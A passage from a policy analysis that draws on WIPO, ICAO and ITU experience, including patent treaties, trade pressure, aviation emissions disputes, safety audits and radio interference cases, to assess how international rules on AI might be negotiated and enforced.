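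The Beijing treaty on film and television performers suggests a fifth factor, which is whether negotiators can leave a disputed point to each country. In 2000 governments agreed on 19 of the treaty's 20 articles but could not agree on who should own an actor's rights once a film is made. They adopted the treaty in 2012 by letting each country decide that point for itself. The Marrakesh treaty likewise lets each country decide on payment, and the design treaty lets each country decide the length of protection. The patent negotiators had less room to do this, because the purpose of their treaty was to replace national choices with common criteria.

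### From patents to AI

A treaty on AI documentation could follow the Patent Law Treaty closely. Governments could agree on one file that a developer submits in every country, listing the model's version, the tests run on it and its safeguards. Developers would save work and regulators could compare models, while each country would still decide for itself whether to allow the model. Given WIPO's record, rival countries could plausibly agree to such a treaty.

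Negotiators of an AI treaty should be careful about copying the closed list, though. A patent office loses little if it can't ask for an extra form. But an AI regulator might learn of a danger that the required file doesn't cover, and a treaty that barred new questions would then make people less safe. A minimum list, which regulators could add to, would avoid this, but companies would save less and so have less reason to support the treaty.

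Governments accepted compulsory disclosure in the genetic resources treaty once they had limited the penalties and spared patent offices from checking what was disclosed. A treaty requiring AI developers to disclose incidents or sources of training data might be agreed on the same terms, but it would do little to deter developers from hiding them.

A limit on AI models' capabilities is much more like the patent criteria. It would decide which products companies may sell, and governments would want exceptions for security, research and industries they consider vital, as they did in Article 2 of the patent draft. The usual remedy is to let each country decide the hardest point, but that would not work here because a dangerous model allowed in one country can cause harm in all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because developing countries feared that patent rules would reduce their access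 to technology, while a capability limit would first affect companies in the United States and China. The likely opponents would therefore be the US and Chinese governments, and an agreement would be less workable without them than without developing countries.

Governments can be cautious even about a study. When WIPO's copyright committee commissioned one on AI training in December 2025, members specified that it implied no commitment to a proposed work plan on digital copyright.

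The Marrakesh Treaty gives some hope that countries can agree on narrow substantive rules for AI. A ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, for instance, would have sympathetic victims and determined campaigners behind it, and would harm little legitimate business. Limits on models that help people make biological weapons would protect far more people, but would probably be harder to agree on, because the companies that would lose revenue already know who they are, while the people who would be protected don't.

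## How powerful states use rival forums and unilateral rules

A government that cannot get its way at WIPO or ICAO can take the subject to another organization where it expects a better result, which scholars call forum shifting. It can also pass its own law and apply it to foreign companies that want to do business there. The United States and the European Union have used these methods on patents, aircraft noise and airlines' carbon emissions, with mixed success.

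### Patents move to the trade talks

The Paris Convention of 1883, WIPO's main treaty on patents, required little of its members. They could refuse to patent medicines, and more than 50 countries did so in the mid-1980s. They could also decide how long patents lasted, and one country chose a single year. Carlos Correa, who led the commission that instructed Argentina's negotiators, gives these figures in the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025).

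Developing countries wanted to loosen the convention further, and governments held four negotiating sessions between 1980 and 1984. The GATT Secretariat's *Activities in Other International Organizations of Possible Interest* (1988) records that the talks deadlocked and that later consultations centred on exclusive compulsory licences. A compulsory licence lets a local firm use a patented invention without the owner's consent, and an exclusive one bars everyone else from using it. If a Swiss company patented a drug in Kenya but never made it there, Kenya could have given a local manufacturer the sole right to make it, possibly excluding even the Swiss company. In 1987 developing countries suggested letting the owner keep using its invention, but this did not revive the conference.

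Meanwhile the United States was trying to move the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Correa says the first US submission, in 1982, surprised many governments because WIPO already existed for this purpose. But a country could respond to a breach of GATT rules with trade restrictions, whereas WIPO's treaties had no such penalty. Watal (2025), who negotiated for India, surmises in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* that rich countries also feared being outvoted at WIPO.

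Rich countries had already blocked the revision they disliked, so fear of losing votes cannot be the whole explanation. They also wanted a stricter treaty, which they could not get at WIPO because developing countries had no reason to agree to one.

GATT members opened the Uruguay Round of trade talks in 1986. Its mandate on intellectual property was ambiguous, and for more than two years developing countries insisted that it covered only counterfeit goods. Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan wanted a broader agreement. According to Watal, in 1988 they drew up a legal text very close to the final one.

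The United States also pressured individual countries through Section 301 of its Trade Act, which allows it to restrict imports from a country whose practices it considers unfair. Brazil had abolished patents on medicines in 1945 and on the processes for making them in 1969 (Reagan Library, 1988). In October 1988, President Ronald Reagan imposed duties of 100% on certain Brazilian goods. Raghavan (1988), a journalist in Geneva, estimated that the duties affected about $40 million of trade and saw them as an attempt to change Brazil's position in the Uruguay Round. Brazil had already complained to GATT that the action was unilateral and discriminatory. The United States lifted the duties in 1990, after Brazil's government promised a new patent law.

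The United States also put pressure on India, which it listed in 1989 among countries with weak intellectual property protection under its Special 301 procedure. Watal says the Indian government began to analyse intellectual property seriously as a trade issue only then.

Tariffs on $40 million of goods were a small cost for an economy as large as Brazil's. The bigger inducement probably came from the trade talks. Correa was at the round's mid-term review in Montreal when developing countries heard that they would get no concessions on agriculture or textiles without an agreement on intellectual property. Many of them needed those concessions more than the freedom to copy drugs.

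The 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires governments to grant patents in nearly all fields of technology, lasting at least 20 years from the application. If a country breaks the agreement and refuses to change its law, the WTO can authorize the complaining country to raise tariffs on the offender's goods.

Correa thinks "coercion" describes the negotiation better than bargaining between equals. Watal's account is less bleak. The United States wanted to allow compulsory licences on very few grounds. India proposed one set of conditions for both these licences and government use of patents, and the European Union, Canada and Japan supported the idea, which left the United States isolated. The agreement also does not define an invention, and India later used this freedom to refuse patents on minor changes to existing drugs. So other countries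 could get some of what they wanted even in a forum that the strongest country had chosen, mainly where rich countries disagreed with each other.

Unilateral American sanctions continued under the WTO's binding dispute system, which developing countries had also hoped would end them. India has been on the Special 301 list every year since 1989. In July 2026 Brazil was again defending itself in a Section 301 case that included complaints about intellectual property (Government of Brazil, *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301*, 2026). The United States has also weakened the dispute system it once wanted. By December 2019 it had blocked so many appointments to the WTO's appeals body that the body could no longer hear cases.

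### The failure of ACTA

Rich countries tried to change forums again in the 2000s. By then developing countries were better organized at both the WTO and WIPO. Led by African states, they obtained a WTO declaration in 2001 that confirmed their right to issue compulsory licences for medicines. The United States and Japan therefore promoted the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) outside both organizations. The European Union and ten countries, including Canada, South Korea, Mexico and Morocco, negotiated it without China, India or Brazil.

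The governments negotiating the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) finished a text in 2010, after little more than two years of formal talks. It called for stronger border checks, criminal penalties and measures against online piracy. The governments had negotiated mostly in secret and published no draft until April 2010, so many people learned about ACTA from leaks. Critics feared that internet providers would have to police their customers. Large protests spread from Poland to other European countries early in 2012, and in July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA needed six ratifications to enter into force, but only Japan ratified it.

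Negotiating ACTA in a small group kept out foreign opponents, but the members still faced opposition at home. They also had little leverage over other countries, because China lost nothing by staying out of ACTA, whereas a country that stayed out of TRIPS would have lost access to the new trade system. Like-minded countries drafting AI safety rules could also face opposition in their own parliaments, especially if the rules affect what people may do online.

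### The EU's rule on noisy aircraft

The European Union's dispute with the United States over aircraft noise began with a unilateral rule but stayed within ICAO. Governments had agreed that by April 2002 they would phase out aircraft that met only ICAO's older noise standard, Chapter 2. Airlines could keep an old aircraft flying by fitting its engines with a hushkit, a kind of muffler that reduced the noise just enough to meet the newer standard, Chapter 3.

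The number of hushkitted aircraft in the United States rose from 650 in 1996 to 1,800 in December 1999, according to Agence Europe's *Two parties remain fundamentally true to their positions over planes*. European governments feared that many of these aircraft would end up at their airports.

In April 1999 the EU adopted a regulation to keep out hushkitted aircraft. From 4 May 2000 no member state could add one to its register, even if it met ICAO's Chapter 3 noise standard, according to FlightGlobal's *The 'hushkit war' between Europe and the USA is no nearer compromise*. From April 2002 foreign airlines could bring one in only if it had been flying in Europe before May 2000. The rule restricted aircraft by their design instead of their measured noise, and American companies had made most of the aircraft it affected. The United States therefore saw it as a trade barrier and a break with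 ICAO's uniform standards.

On 14 March 2000 the United States took the dispute to ICAO's Council under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention. According to FlightGlobal, the EU objected that the two sides had not negotiated enough, that the United States had not first used European courts, and that ICAO had no power to annul a European law. The Council rejected all three objections that November and urged the two sides to keep talking. Its president, Assad Kotaite, mediated in 2001. It was unclear what a ruling against the EU would have achieved, because only the Assembly could have suspended European states' votes, and FlightGlobal doubted it would do so over noise.

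ICAO's members changed the rules while the case was pending. In June 2001 the Council adopted a stricter standard, Chapter 4, for new types of aircraft. That autumn the Assembly unanimously agreed on a "balanced approach", according to AIN's *EU-U.S. hush-kit battle ends in ‘balanced approach’ pact* (2008). Under this policy, an airport with a noise problem considers quieter aircraft, better land-use planning and different flight procedures before turning to bans. In October the EU agreed to withdraw its regulation and the United States agreed to withdraw its complaint (Agence Europe, 2001). The EU repealed the rule in April 2002, and the United States dropped its case against 14 of the 15 member states but kept it against Belgium, which had its own airport restrictions.

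The EU gave up the rule but kept much of what it wanted. Its new directive let airports restrict aircraft that only just met Chapter 3, including many hushkitted ones, if the authorities assessed each airport separately. ICAO was already working on a stricter standard before the dispute, so the European rule did not cause it. But the rule gave the United States more reason to avoid delay. An American aviation official had warned in the same FlightGlobal article that governments would act on their own if international progress stalled.

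### Charging foreign airlines for carbon

In 2008 the EU decided to include international flights in its Emissions Trading System (ETS) from 2012. Companies in the ETS must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they buy many of these allowances. The law covered the full length of every flight to or from Europe, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London would have needed allowances for emissions over Nevada and the Atlantic as well as England.

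ICAO had worked on aviation emissions since the 1990s without agreeing on a binding measure. Under its own emissions scheme, the EU offered to exempt flights arriving from countries with equivalent policies, and an international agreement could have replaced the scheme. But other governments considered the scheme an attempt to tax activity outside Europe. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines from joining without permission, and more than 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and India, met in Moscow and listed possible countermeasures. Airbus said China was holding up orders for its aircraft. In November the United States adopted a law allowing its transport secretary to bar American airlines from taking part.

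The EU retreated that month when it "stopped the clock", limiting the scheme to flights within the European Economic Area (EEA), the EU and three of its neighbours. It said this would give ICAO time to act. Four years later, ICAO's Assembly adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). The European threat probably hastened this, although the 2015 Paris Agreement had also put pressure on governments to include aviation in their climate policy.

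CORSIA requires much less of airlines than the ETS does. Under CORSIA, airlines buy credits from climate projects elsewhere, and only for emissions above 85% of the 2019 level, according to the German think tank SWP (2026). If emissions on the routes it covers were 100 million tonnes in 2019 and are now 105 million, airlines must offset 20 million tonnes, or 19%. Under the ETS, they would need allowances for all 105 million. An industry group quoted by Euronews (2026) estimates that CORSIA covers about 60% of emissions from international flights. If that is right and emissions had grown equally on all routes, airlines would offset about 11% of the total. The benefit would be smaller still if some of the projects would have gone ahead without the airlines' money.

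EU law made the exemption temporary, so the threat remained. The Commission had to assess CORSIA by 1 July 2026, and the ETS was likely to expand to all departing flights from January 2027 if CORSIA covered less than 70% of emissions or did not match the Paris Agreement's goals. The assessment was unfavourable. The SASHA Coalition, which campaigns for cleaner aviation, cites it in *EU ETS proposal* as confirmation that CORSIA is not working.

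The Commission nevertheless proposed only a partial expansion on 17 July 2026. From 2029 the ETS would cover departing flights within a radius of 5,000 kilometres, so an airline would pay for emissions on a flight from Paris to Dubai but not on one from Paris to New York. The campaign group T&E calculates in *EU takes half-hearted step towards taxing international flights* that 47% of European aviation would remain exempt and about €4.2 billion in revenue would be lost. After a new assessment in 2032, the EU could cover all departing flights or return to covering only flights within the EEA, according to GreenAir News.

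ICAO (2026) objected even to this plan the same day, saying the expansion would undermine the only global measure on these emissions. Destination 2050, an alliance of European aviation companies, had already warned in a letter of an even stronger foreign backlash than in 2012. Some member states had asked the Council of the EU to keep the existing split. The Commission's plan still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states, who need to decide before the present exemption expires.

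The distance limit exempts flights to the United States and China, whose retaliation would hurt most. The EU has also extended its pause three times since 2012, so other governments have good reason to expect another extension whenever CORSIA falls short.

### When outside pressure works

A unilateral rule affects negotiations by changing what other countries get if the talks fail. Suppose a country gets 2 units of benefit under present arrangements and would get 1 from a proposed treaty, so it refuses to sign. A stronger country then threatens a trade measure that would leave the first country 3 units worse off if the talks fail. The first country would then end up with −1, so the treaty is now its better option, even though the treaty's terms are the same.

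The threat must be believable. Suppose imposing the measure would do the stronger country 1 unit of harm, and the treaty would bring it 2 units of benefit. Carrying out the threat makes sense if it is likely enough to succeed. If the target can retaliate and do 4 units of harm, the stronger country would do better to drop the threat. In the 1980s the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, reported that merely starting a Section 301 case could give American negotiators leverage. Bello and Holmer, in *Special 301*, praised the way the United States had used its newer procedure but warned against harsher action.

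| Dispute | Pressure from outside | What the other side could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPS | American tariffs; no farm or textile concessions without a deal | Little | A binding treaty, with some concessions to developing countries |
| ACTA | None on countries that stayed out | Ignore it | The agreement never entered into force |
| Hushkits | A European ban on certain aircraft | Complain to ICAO and threaten trade measures | The EU withdrew the ban; ICAO agreed a common policy on noise |
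| Aviation emissions | European charges on foreign airlines | Forbid airlines to comply; hold up aircraft orders | The EU paused the charges; ICAO adopted a weaker scheme |

Pressure worked most fully when the target could not retaliate. When both sides were strong, pressure got ICAO to act, but on terms neither side would have chosen alone. It also helped that the target knew how to end the pressure. Brazil could pass a patent law, and other governments could replace the European carbon charge with a global scheme.

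### The EU AI Act as pressure

Like the carbon law, the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies. An American or Chinese developer must follow it to sell in Europe, whether or not there is an international agreement. The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, including the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon.

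There is some evidence that the EU's AI rules change what foreign companies do. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with those rules, while Meta refused. A developer that already meets the EU's requirements loses little if an international standard requires the same, and gains if the standard also binds its competitors.

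The evidence that it influences governments is much weaker, and the EU's delays have not helped. A company that follows an official European standard can presume it complies with the law, but almost none of these standards exist yet. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the organizations writing them for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on how developers manage quality, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

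The EU gave missing standards as one reason for postponing its rules on high-risk AI systems. The rules for stand-alone systems now take effect in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act regulates too much, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only bought itself time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the changes as a broad pause. The warning is correct for frontier AI, because the EU left the main duties on general-purpose models in place. But a government deciding whether to negotiate would notice that the EU postponed its high-risk rules when it was not ready to apply them.

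American retaliation is also possible. In July 2026 members of Congress urged Trump to open a Section 301 case against the EU's laws on digital markets and online services (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Three days later Trump announced an investigation over European fines on technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). In August the United States pressed the EU to ease its rules on companies' supply chains (CNA, *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments*, 2026). None of these complaints is known to target the AI Act, so they do not explain its delays. But they show that the United States is willing to use trade measures against European laws that affect its companies. The EU would be in a better position than Brazil was in 1988, because it has a huge market and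 could answer with tariffs.

The Act also does not offer to exempt developers whose governments join an international agreement on frontier AI. A similar offer made the carbon law useful in negotiations. An American company would have to comply with the Act in Europe even if the US government signed such an agreement, so the Act gives that government little reason to sign.

### Chip controls without a demand

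American controls on AI chips put more pressure on governments. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. For a long time China had no equally good supplier.

But the United States has not said that China could buy the chips if it accepted AI safety rules. The export controls are meant to slow China's military and technological progress, and no Chinese safety law would end them. Because they hurt China whether or not it negotiates, they give it a reason to build its own chips but little reason to sign a safety agreement.

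The United States has since offered to relax its export controls on chips in return for money. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a less powerful chip, the H20, to China for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%. China could retaliate because manufacturers everywhere depend on its rare earth metals, so this dispute was more like the one over airline emissions than the pressure on Brazil. China restricted exports of several of these metals in April 2025 and announced broader limits in October. That autumn the two governments suspended some of their measures against each other.

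Attaching conditions to chip exports might work better on countries without China's leverage. The Biden administration came close to this in January 2025, with a rule that capped exports to most countries but gave larger allowances to data centre operators that met security requirements. Trump's administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. A similar rule could require a government to license its frontier developers, as proposed for the IAIO. It would become less effective as other suppliers improved, because countries could buy good chips elsewhere. Kazakhstan, which belongs to both Pax Silica and WAICO, may already be keeping open the option of buying from other suppliers.

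## How far the three bodies can make states comply

A condition on chip exports would work only if somebody could check whether a country really licensed its AI developers. ICAO has more experience of checking governments than the ITU or WIPO, but for half a century it made no such checks and relied on states to report on themselves. Many neither followed its standards nor told it how their own rules differed. A small aviation ministry might receive hundreds of pages of new rules and have nobody to compare them with national law. If it didn't reply, ICAO assumed that it accepted them.

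### The crash that led to inspections

On 25 January 1990 a Boeing 707 of the Colombian airline Avianca ran out of fuel while waiting to land in New York and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. Investigators mainly blamed the crew, who had not clearly told controllers that they had an emergency. But the crash made American officials ask how well foreign governments supervised the airlines that flew to the United States. Until then the FAA had largely assumed that those governments met ICAO's standards.

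In 1992 the FAA set up a programme to assess foreign regulators, and it began publishing the results in 1994. It now rates a country Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. Microsoft gives the example of Mexico, which the FAA downgraded in May 2021. The FAA provided technical help and restored Mexico's Category 1 rating in September 2023, so Mexican airlines could not add routes to the world's largest air travel market for more than two years.

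The European Union has had a common blacklist of airlines since 2006. It bans individual airlines with serious safety problems, and it can ban every airline that a country's regulator has certified if that regulator is too weak.

ICAO began its own assessments in 1996. They were voluntary and confidential, so a government with a weak regulator could avoid one, or have one without other countries learning the details. In 1998 the Assembly agreed to make audits compulsory, and the new programme started in January 1999. ICAO attributes the change to a rise in accidents in the late 1980s and the 1990s. The American ratings probably helped too, because a government that the FAA was going to judge anyway had little to lose from an audit by an organization it belonged to.

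### Inside an ICAO audit

ICAO audits governments, not airlines or airports. Auditors work through a list of protocol questions based on the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standards and related guidance. The list in use from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. A question might be whether the regulator has a plan for inspecting airlines and follows it. The state has to produce evidence, such as the plan itself, inspectors' training records and reports of past inspections. If the evidence is inadequate, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. They leave out questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft.

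Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements", the parts that ICAO thinks every working safety oversight system needs. The table gives the average share of satisfactory answers across 159 states.

| Critical element | What auditors look for | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | A law that lets inspectors see aircraft, staff and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed national rules that match ICAO's annexes | 65.8% | 74.9% |
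| 3. Organization | An authority with enough people and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Technical staff | Qualified inspectors who receive regular training | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures and equipment for inspectors | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on airlines, pilots and others before they start work | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspections after that | 58.6% | 63.1% |
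| 8. Resolving safety issues | Timely correction of problems, with penalties if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

A state's overall score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. Every question has the same weight, so a poor procedure for updating regulations can lower the score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to flight safety, and another for elements 6 to 8.

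After the audit, the state corrects the problems and sends ICAO evidence. ICAO changes an answer only after checking this evidence, either at its headquarters or by sending a team. These teams look at corrections to earlier findings, so the score usually rises. Nigeria's score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after a visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. If the same questions applied both times, Nigeria had corrected about 71% of the questions it had failed.

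ICAO's most serious finding is a significant safety concern. ICAO issues one when a state lets an airline, for example, operate without meeting the minimum requirements, and this puts international flights at immediate risk. If the state does not fix the problem within a short time, ICAO posts a warning, usually called a red flag, on its public website. The airline can still fly wherever governments allow it.

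### Better laws, too few inspectors

The worldwide average score was 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. It had risen from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% in 2024, and at that pace it would reach 75% in about ten more years.

Governments have improved more at setting up regulators than at doing the regulating. Scores for the first five elements, which cover what a regulator needs before it can start work, rose by an average of 9.6 points in those ten years, compared with 3.7 points for licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues. ICAO's regional figures for 2024 show a similar gap.

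| Region | Aviation law | Surveillance | Resolving safety issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 84.5% | 76.8% | 70.5% |
| Middle East | 83.7% | 68.0% | 60.9% |
| South America | 78.3% | 62.1% | 63.9% |
| Asia and Pacific | 69.0% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 74.5% | 58.1% | 56.6% |
| Eastern and southern Africa | 73.5% | 46.4% | 37.6% |
| Western and central Africa | 82.6% | 48.5% | 35.7% |

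Western and central African countries score almost as well as European ones on their aviation laws but only about half as well on resolving safety issues. A parliament can adapt another country's law fairly quickly, but inspections need trained people every year. ICAO found that 45% of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff, partly because airlines pay more. Some 35% of states have no effective way to make sure the regulator has enough money. AI regulators would have the same trouble, and the companies they regulate can pay much more than airlines.

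Lack of money does not explain every failure to comply. Under the Chicago Convention, countries must investigate accidents and publish their findings, but they completed only 63% of the reports for 2019 to 2023 as the rules require, according to 256 Business News' *Africa's aviation safety improves in 2025*. Engineering News' *Africa's air safety record improved last year* gives rates of 19% for sub-Saharan Africa and 75% for Europe. The highest regional rate was 81%, in the Commonwealth of Independent States. European governments can afford to investigate crashes, so some of their reports are probably missing because the work was a low priority or because lawyers intervened.

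ICAO's checks are also infrequent. It has audited 187 states since 1999, but by the end of 2024 it had not audited or followed up on 28 of them under its present system. It had never audited six members, including Somalia and Yemen. ICAO carried out 20 audits and other checks in 2025, with seven postponements, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). At that rate, it would need nearly ten years to reach every member once. It made 2,862 new findings in 2025 and closed 985. Anyone can compare countries in ICAO's online tool, *Safety Audit Results*, but a score may describe a regulator as it was many years ago. Serkan Simitcioglu, who now runs the programme, wants to explore a time limit on old results.

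### Thailand's red flag

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found that its aviation department had certified airlines without properly checking that they met international requirements. Thailand did not correct this in time, and ICAO posted a red flag against the country in June.

Japan, South Korea and China had already begun restricting new flights by Thai airlines in March. NokScoot, a new low-cost airline, could not start its planned flights to Japan and South Korea. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2. Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles service that October, so it lost no existing route, but no Thai airline could start new flights to the United States. The EU also reviewed Thailand's case in December and kept Thai airlines under observation but did not ban them.

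Thailand received nearly 30 million foreign visitors in 2015, so it had a strong reason to avoid losing many flights. It replaced the aviation department with a new regulator, brought in British specialists and made airlines requalify for their certificates. Airlines that had not requalified by September 2017 had to stop flying abroad. ICAO removed the red flag that October. The military government used its special powers to push the changes through, so a country with an ordinary parliament might have taken longer under the same pressure.

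The FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had removed the red flag. The two organizations make separate judgements, and correcting ICAO's most urgent concern was not enough to satisfy American inspectors. Thailand lost business because of decisions by governments in Tokyo, Seoul, Beijing and Washington. ICAO's audit showed them where the problems were, and they might not have acted together without it, but ICAO itself did not restrict any flights.

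Governments can use the same power against a much stronger country. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft and European regulators followed. The US regulator, the FAA, had certified the aircraft and still considered it safe to fly, but grounded it two days after China did.

### Whether audits and blacklists save lives

ICAO argues that its audits have helped to make flying safer. Its analysts took the lowest annual rate of fatal accidents from 1975 to 1999 and applied it to the growing traffic of later years. Actual fatal accidents were well below this projection. But, as with the longer fall in accidents since 1944, other changes may explain much of the difference, including the American and European restrictions. ICAO lists technology among the causes. A better test would compare audited countries with similar unaudited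 ones, but ICAO has audited nearly every country.

ICAO also compared 89 pairs of successive audits of the same countries. Scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. ICAO takes the overall average gain of 4.9 points as a sign that audits help. They may, but 44% of the scores fell. ICAO also considers previous results when choosing which countries to audit next. If it returns more often to countries that did badly, some of them will score higher the next time just because they were unlucky the first time.

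A good audit score doesn't guarantee that every airport follows the rules. South Korea scored almost 99% in its 2008 audit. ICAO's standards call for equipment near runways to break easily if an aircraft hits it, but in December 2024 a Jeju Air jet landed at Muan without its wheels down, ran off the runway and hit a concrete structure that held landing antennas. The crash killed 179 people. Airport facilities contributed to 16% of accidents worldwide in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026).

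Blacklists are harder to test because fatal accidents are so rare. In 2025 there were four in 38 million flights, or about 0.11 per million. A country whose airlines made 100,000 flights a year and were ten times as dangerous as the average would have only one fatal accident about every nine years. Even if a ban changed nothing, there would be a 58% chance of no fatal accidents in the five years after it. Deaths are an even worse measure. They rose from 296 in 2024 to 387 in 2025, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four, because a single crash killed 260 people.

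Comparisons between groups of airlines have more data, but the cause of any difference is unclear. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) counted about 0.9 accidents per million flights in 2024 among airlines that had passed its own safety audit, and about 1.7 among other airlines. The audit may have made airlines safer, or safer airlines may have found it easier to pass.

It is also difficult to separate the effect of ICAO's audits from that of national restrictions. The United States and the EU both consider ICAO's findings, so the countries that lose access to their markets are mostly ones with poor audits. One could compare countries with equally bad scores, according to whether their airlines wanted to fly to America or Europe. If those whose airlines did want to improved faster, the threat of losing access would be a likely reason. Even then, a ban might make European airports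 safer without making any airline safer, because the banned aircraft could keep flying elsewhere.

### Russia and flight MH17

Thailand's government wanted more international flights, so other countries could put pressure on it by withholding them. Russia's conduct over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 is a harder test. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed the aircraft over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Investigators concluded that the missile came from a Russian-made Buk launcher. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men, two of them Russian, and Russia has refused to extradite them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia files ICJ appeal over MH17 plane crash ruling* (2025).

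Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before ICAO's Council in March 2022 over the downing of flight MH17. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which forbids the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia appeals UN court ruling over MH17*. The Council ruled against Russia in 2025, on 12 May according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia appeals UN aviation ruling holding it responsible for MH17 downing*, or on 30 June according to the American Society of International Law. The French foreign ministry said the Council had never gone so far in such a case.

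On 18 September 2025 Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. According to AP (2025), it contests the Council's jurisdiction, reading of the law, findings of fact and procedure. Russia argues, among other things, that the Convention does not apply in armed conflict. Article 89 does leave states free to act in case of war, but if the court accepted Russia's reading, the ban on shooting at airliners would lapse when airliners are in most danger.

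Under Article 86, an appeal suspends a decision of this kind until the court has ruled. So the Council's finding has not yet led to Russia losing its vote or to any payment to the families. But it is a formal judgment that other governments and courts can cite.

Even if Russia loses the appeal, other governments have few aviation penalties left to impose, so Russia has less reason to fear them. The United States and the EU closed their airspace to Russian airlines in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. That year Russia also lost its seat on ICAO's Council, and ICAO red-flagged it after the Russian regulator registered hundreds of foreign-owned aircraft that were still on other countries' registers. Russian airlines kept flying these aircraft at home and to friendly countries.

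### Jamming

The ITU has also had trouble with Russia. In 2024 several European countries complained of interference with their satellites, some of which carried television. Viewers of a children's channel in the Netherlands saw Russian war footage instead. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board concluded that the signals appeared to come from Russian territory and asked Russia to stop them. In January 2025 Peter B. de Selding, who edits the trade publication Space Intel Report, wrote that the ITU was confronting the limits of its power.

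Satellite navigation is even easier to disrupt, because its signals are so weak when they reach a receiver that a transmitter on the ground can drown them out. Airliners over the Baltic have repeatedly lost the signals. ICAO's Assembly condemned Russia over the interference in October 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had a complaint before the Board in March 2026, according to ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026), and the ITU had at least got Lithuania and Russia to meet to discuss the problem. Neither body can switch off a transmitter, and the ITU's exemption for military radio gives governments a ready excuse for interference.

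At the same meeting, the Board received a complaint from Russia about interference with its satellites. The complaint arrived late, and the Board put it off to the next meeting. Russia evidently still finds the ITU useful, which may give it some reason not to ignore the Board completely.

Friendly governments break the radio rules too. Italian FM stations have long interfered with stations in neighbouring countries. The ITU's radio director wrote to Italy's foreign ministry, but in 2026 most neighbours reported a lack of progress. Italy described steps it was taking on digital radio to avoid a legal case by the European Commission, which can take member states to court.

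### Starlink in Iran

The case of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best documented because the ITU has published the Board's decisions from every meeting since March 2023. Under the Radio Regulations, a satellite terminal may transmit from a country only with that country's permission. Iran has not given permission, but many Iranians use smuggled terminals, often to get around their government's censorship. The government that registered the satellite network with the ITU must help stop such transmissions. In this case, Norway registered the network, with the United States as an associated government.

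ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records that in 2023 the Board accepted test results showing that terminals worked inside Iran, and asked Norway and the United States to have them disabled. The two governments replied that Starlink's contracts prohibited use there and that the company had disabled the terminals Iran had identified. They said that checking every terminal's location was impractical. In 2024 the Board pointed out that users in Iran had seen a warning in English and Persian, which suggested that the system could detect their location. In November 2025 it noted that Starlink had recently found and disabled over 2,500 terminals in another area.

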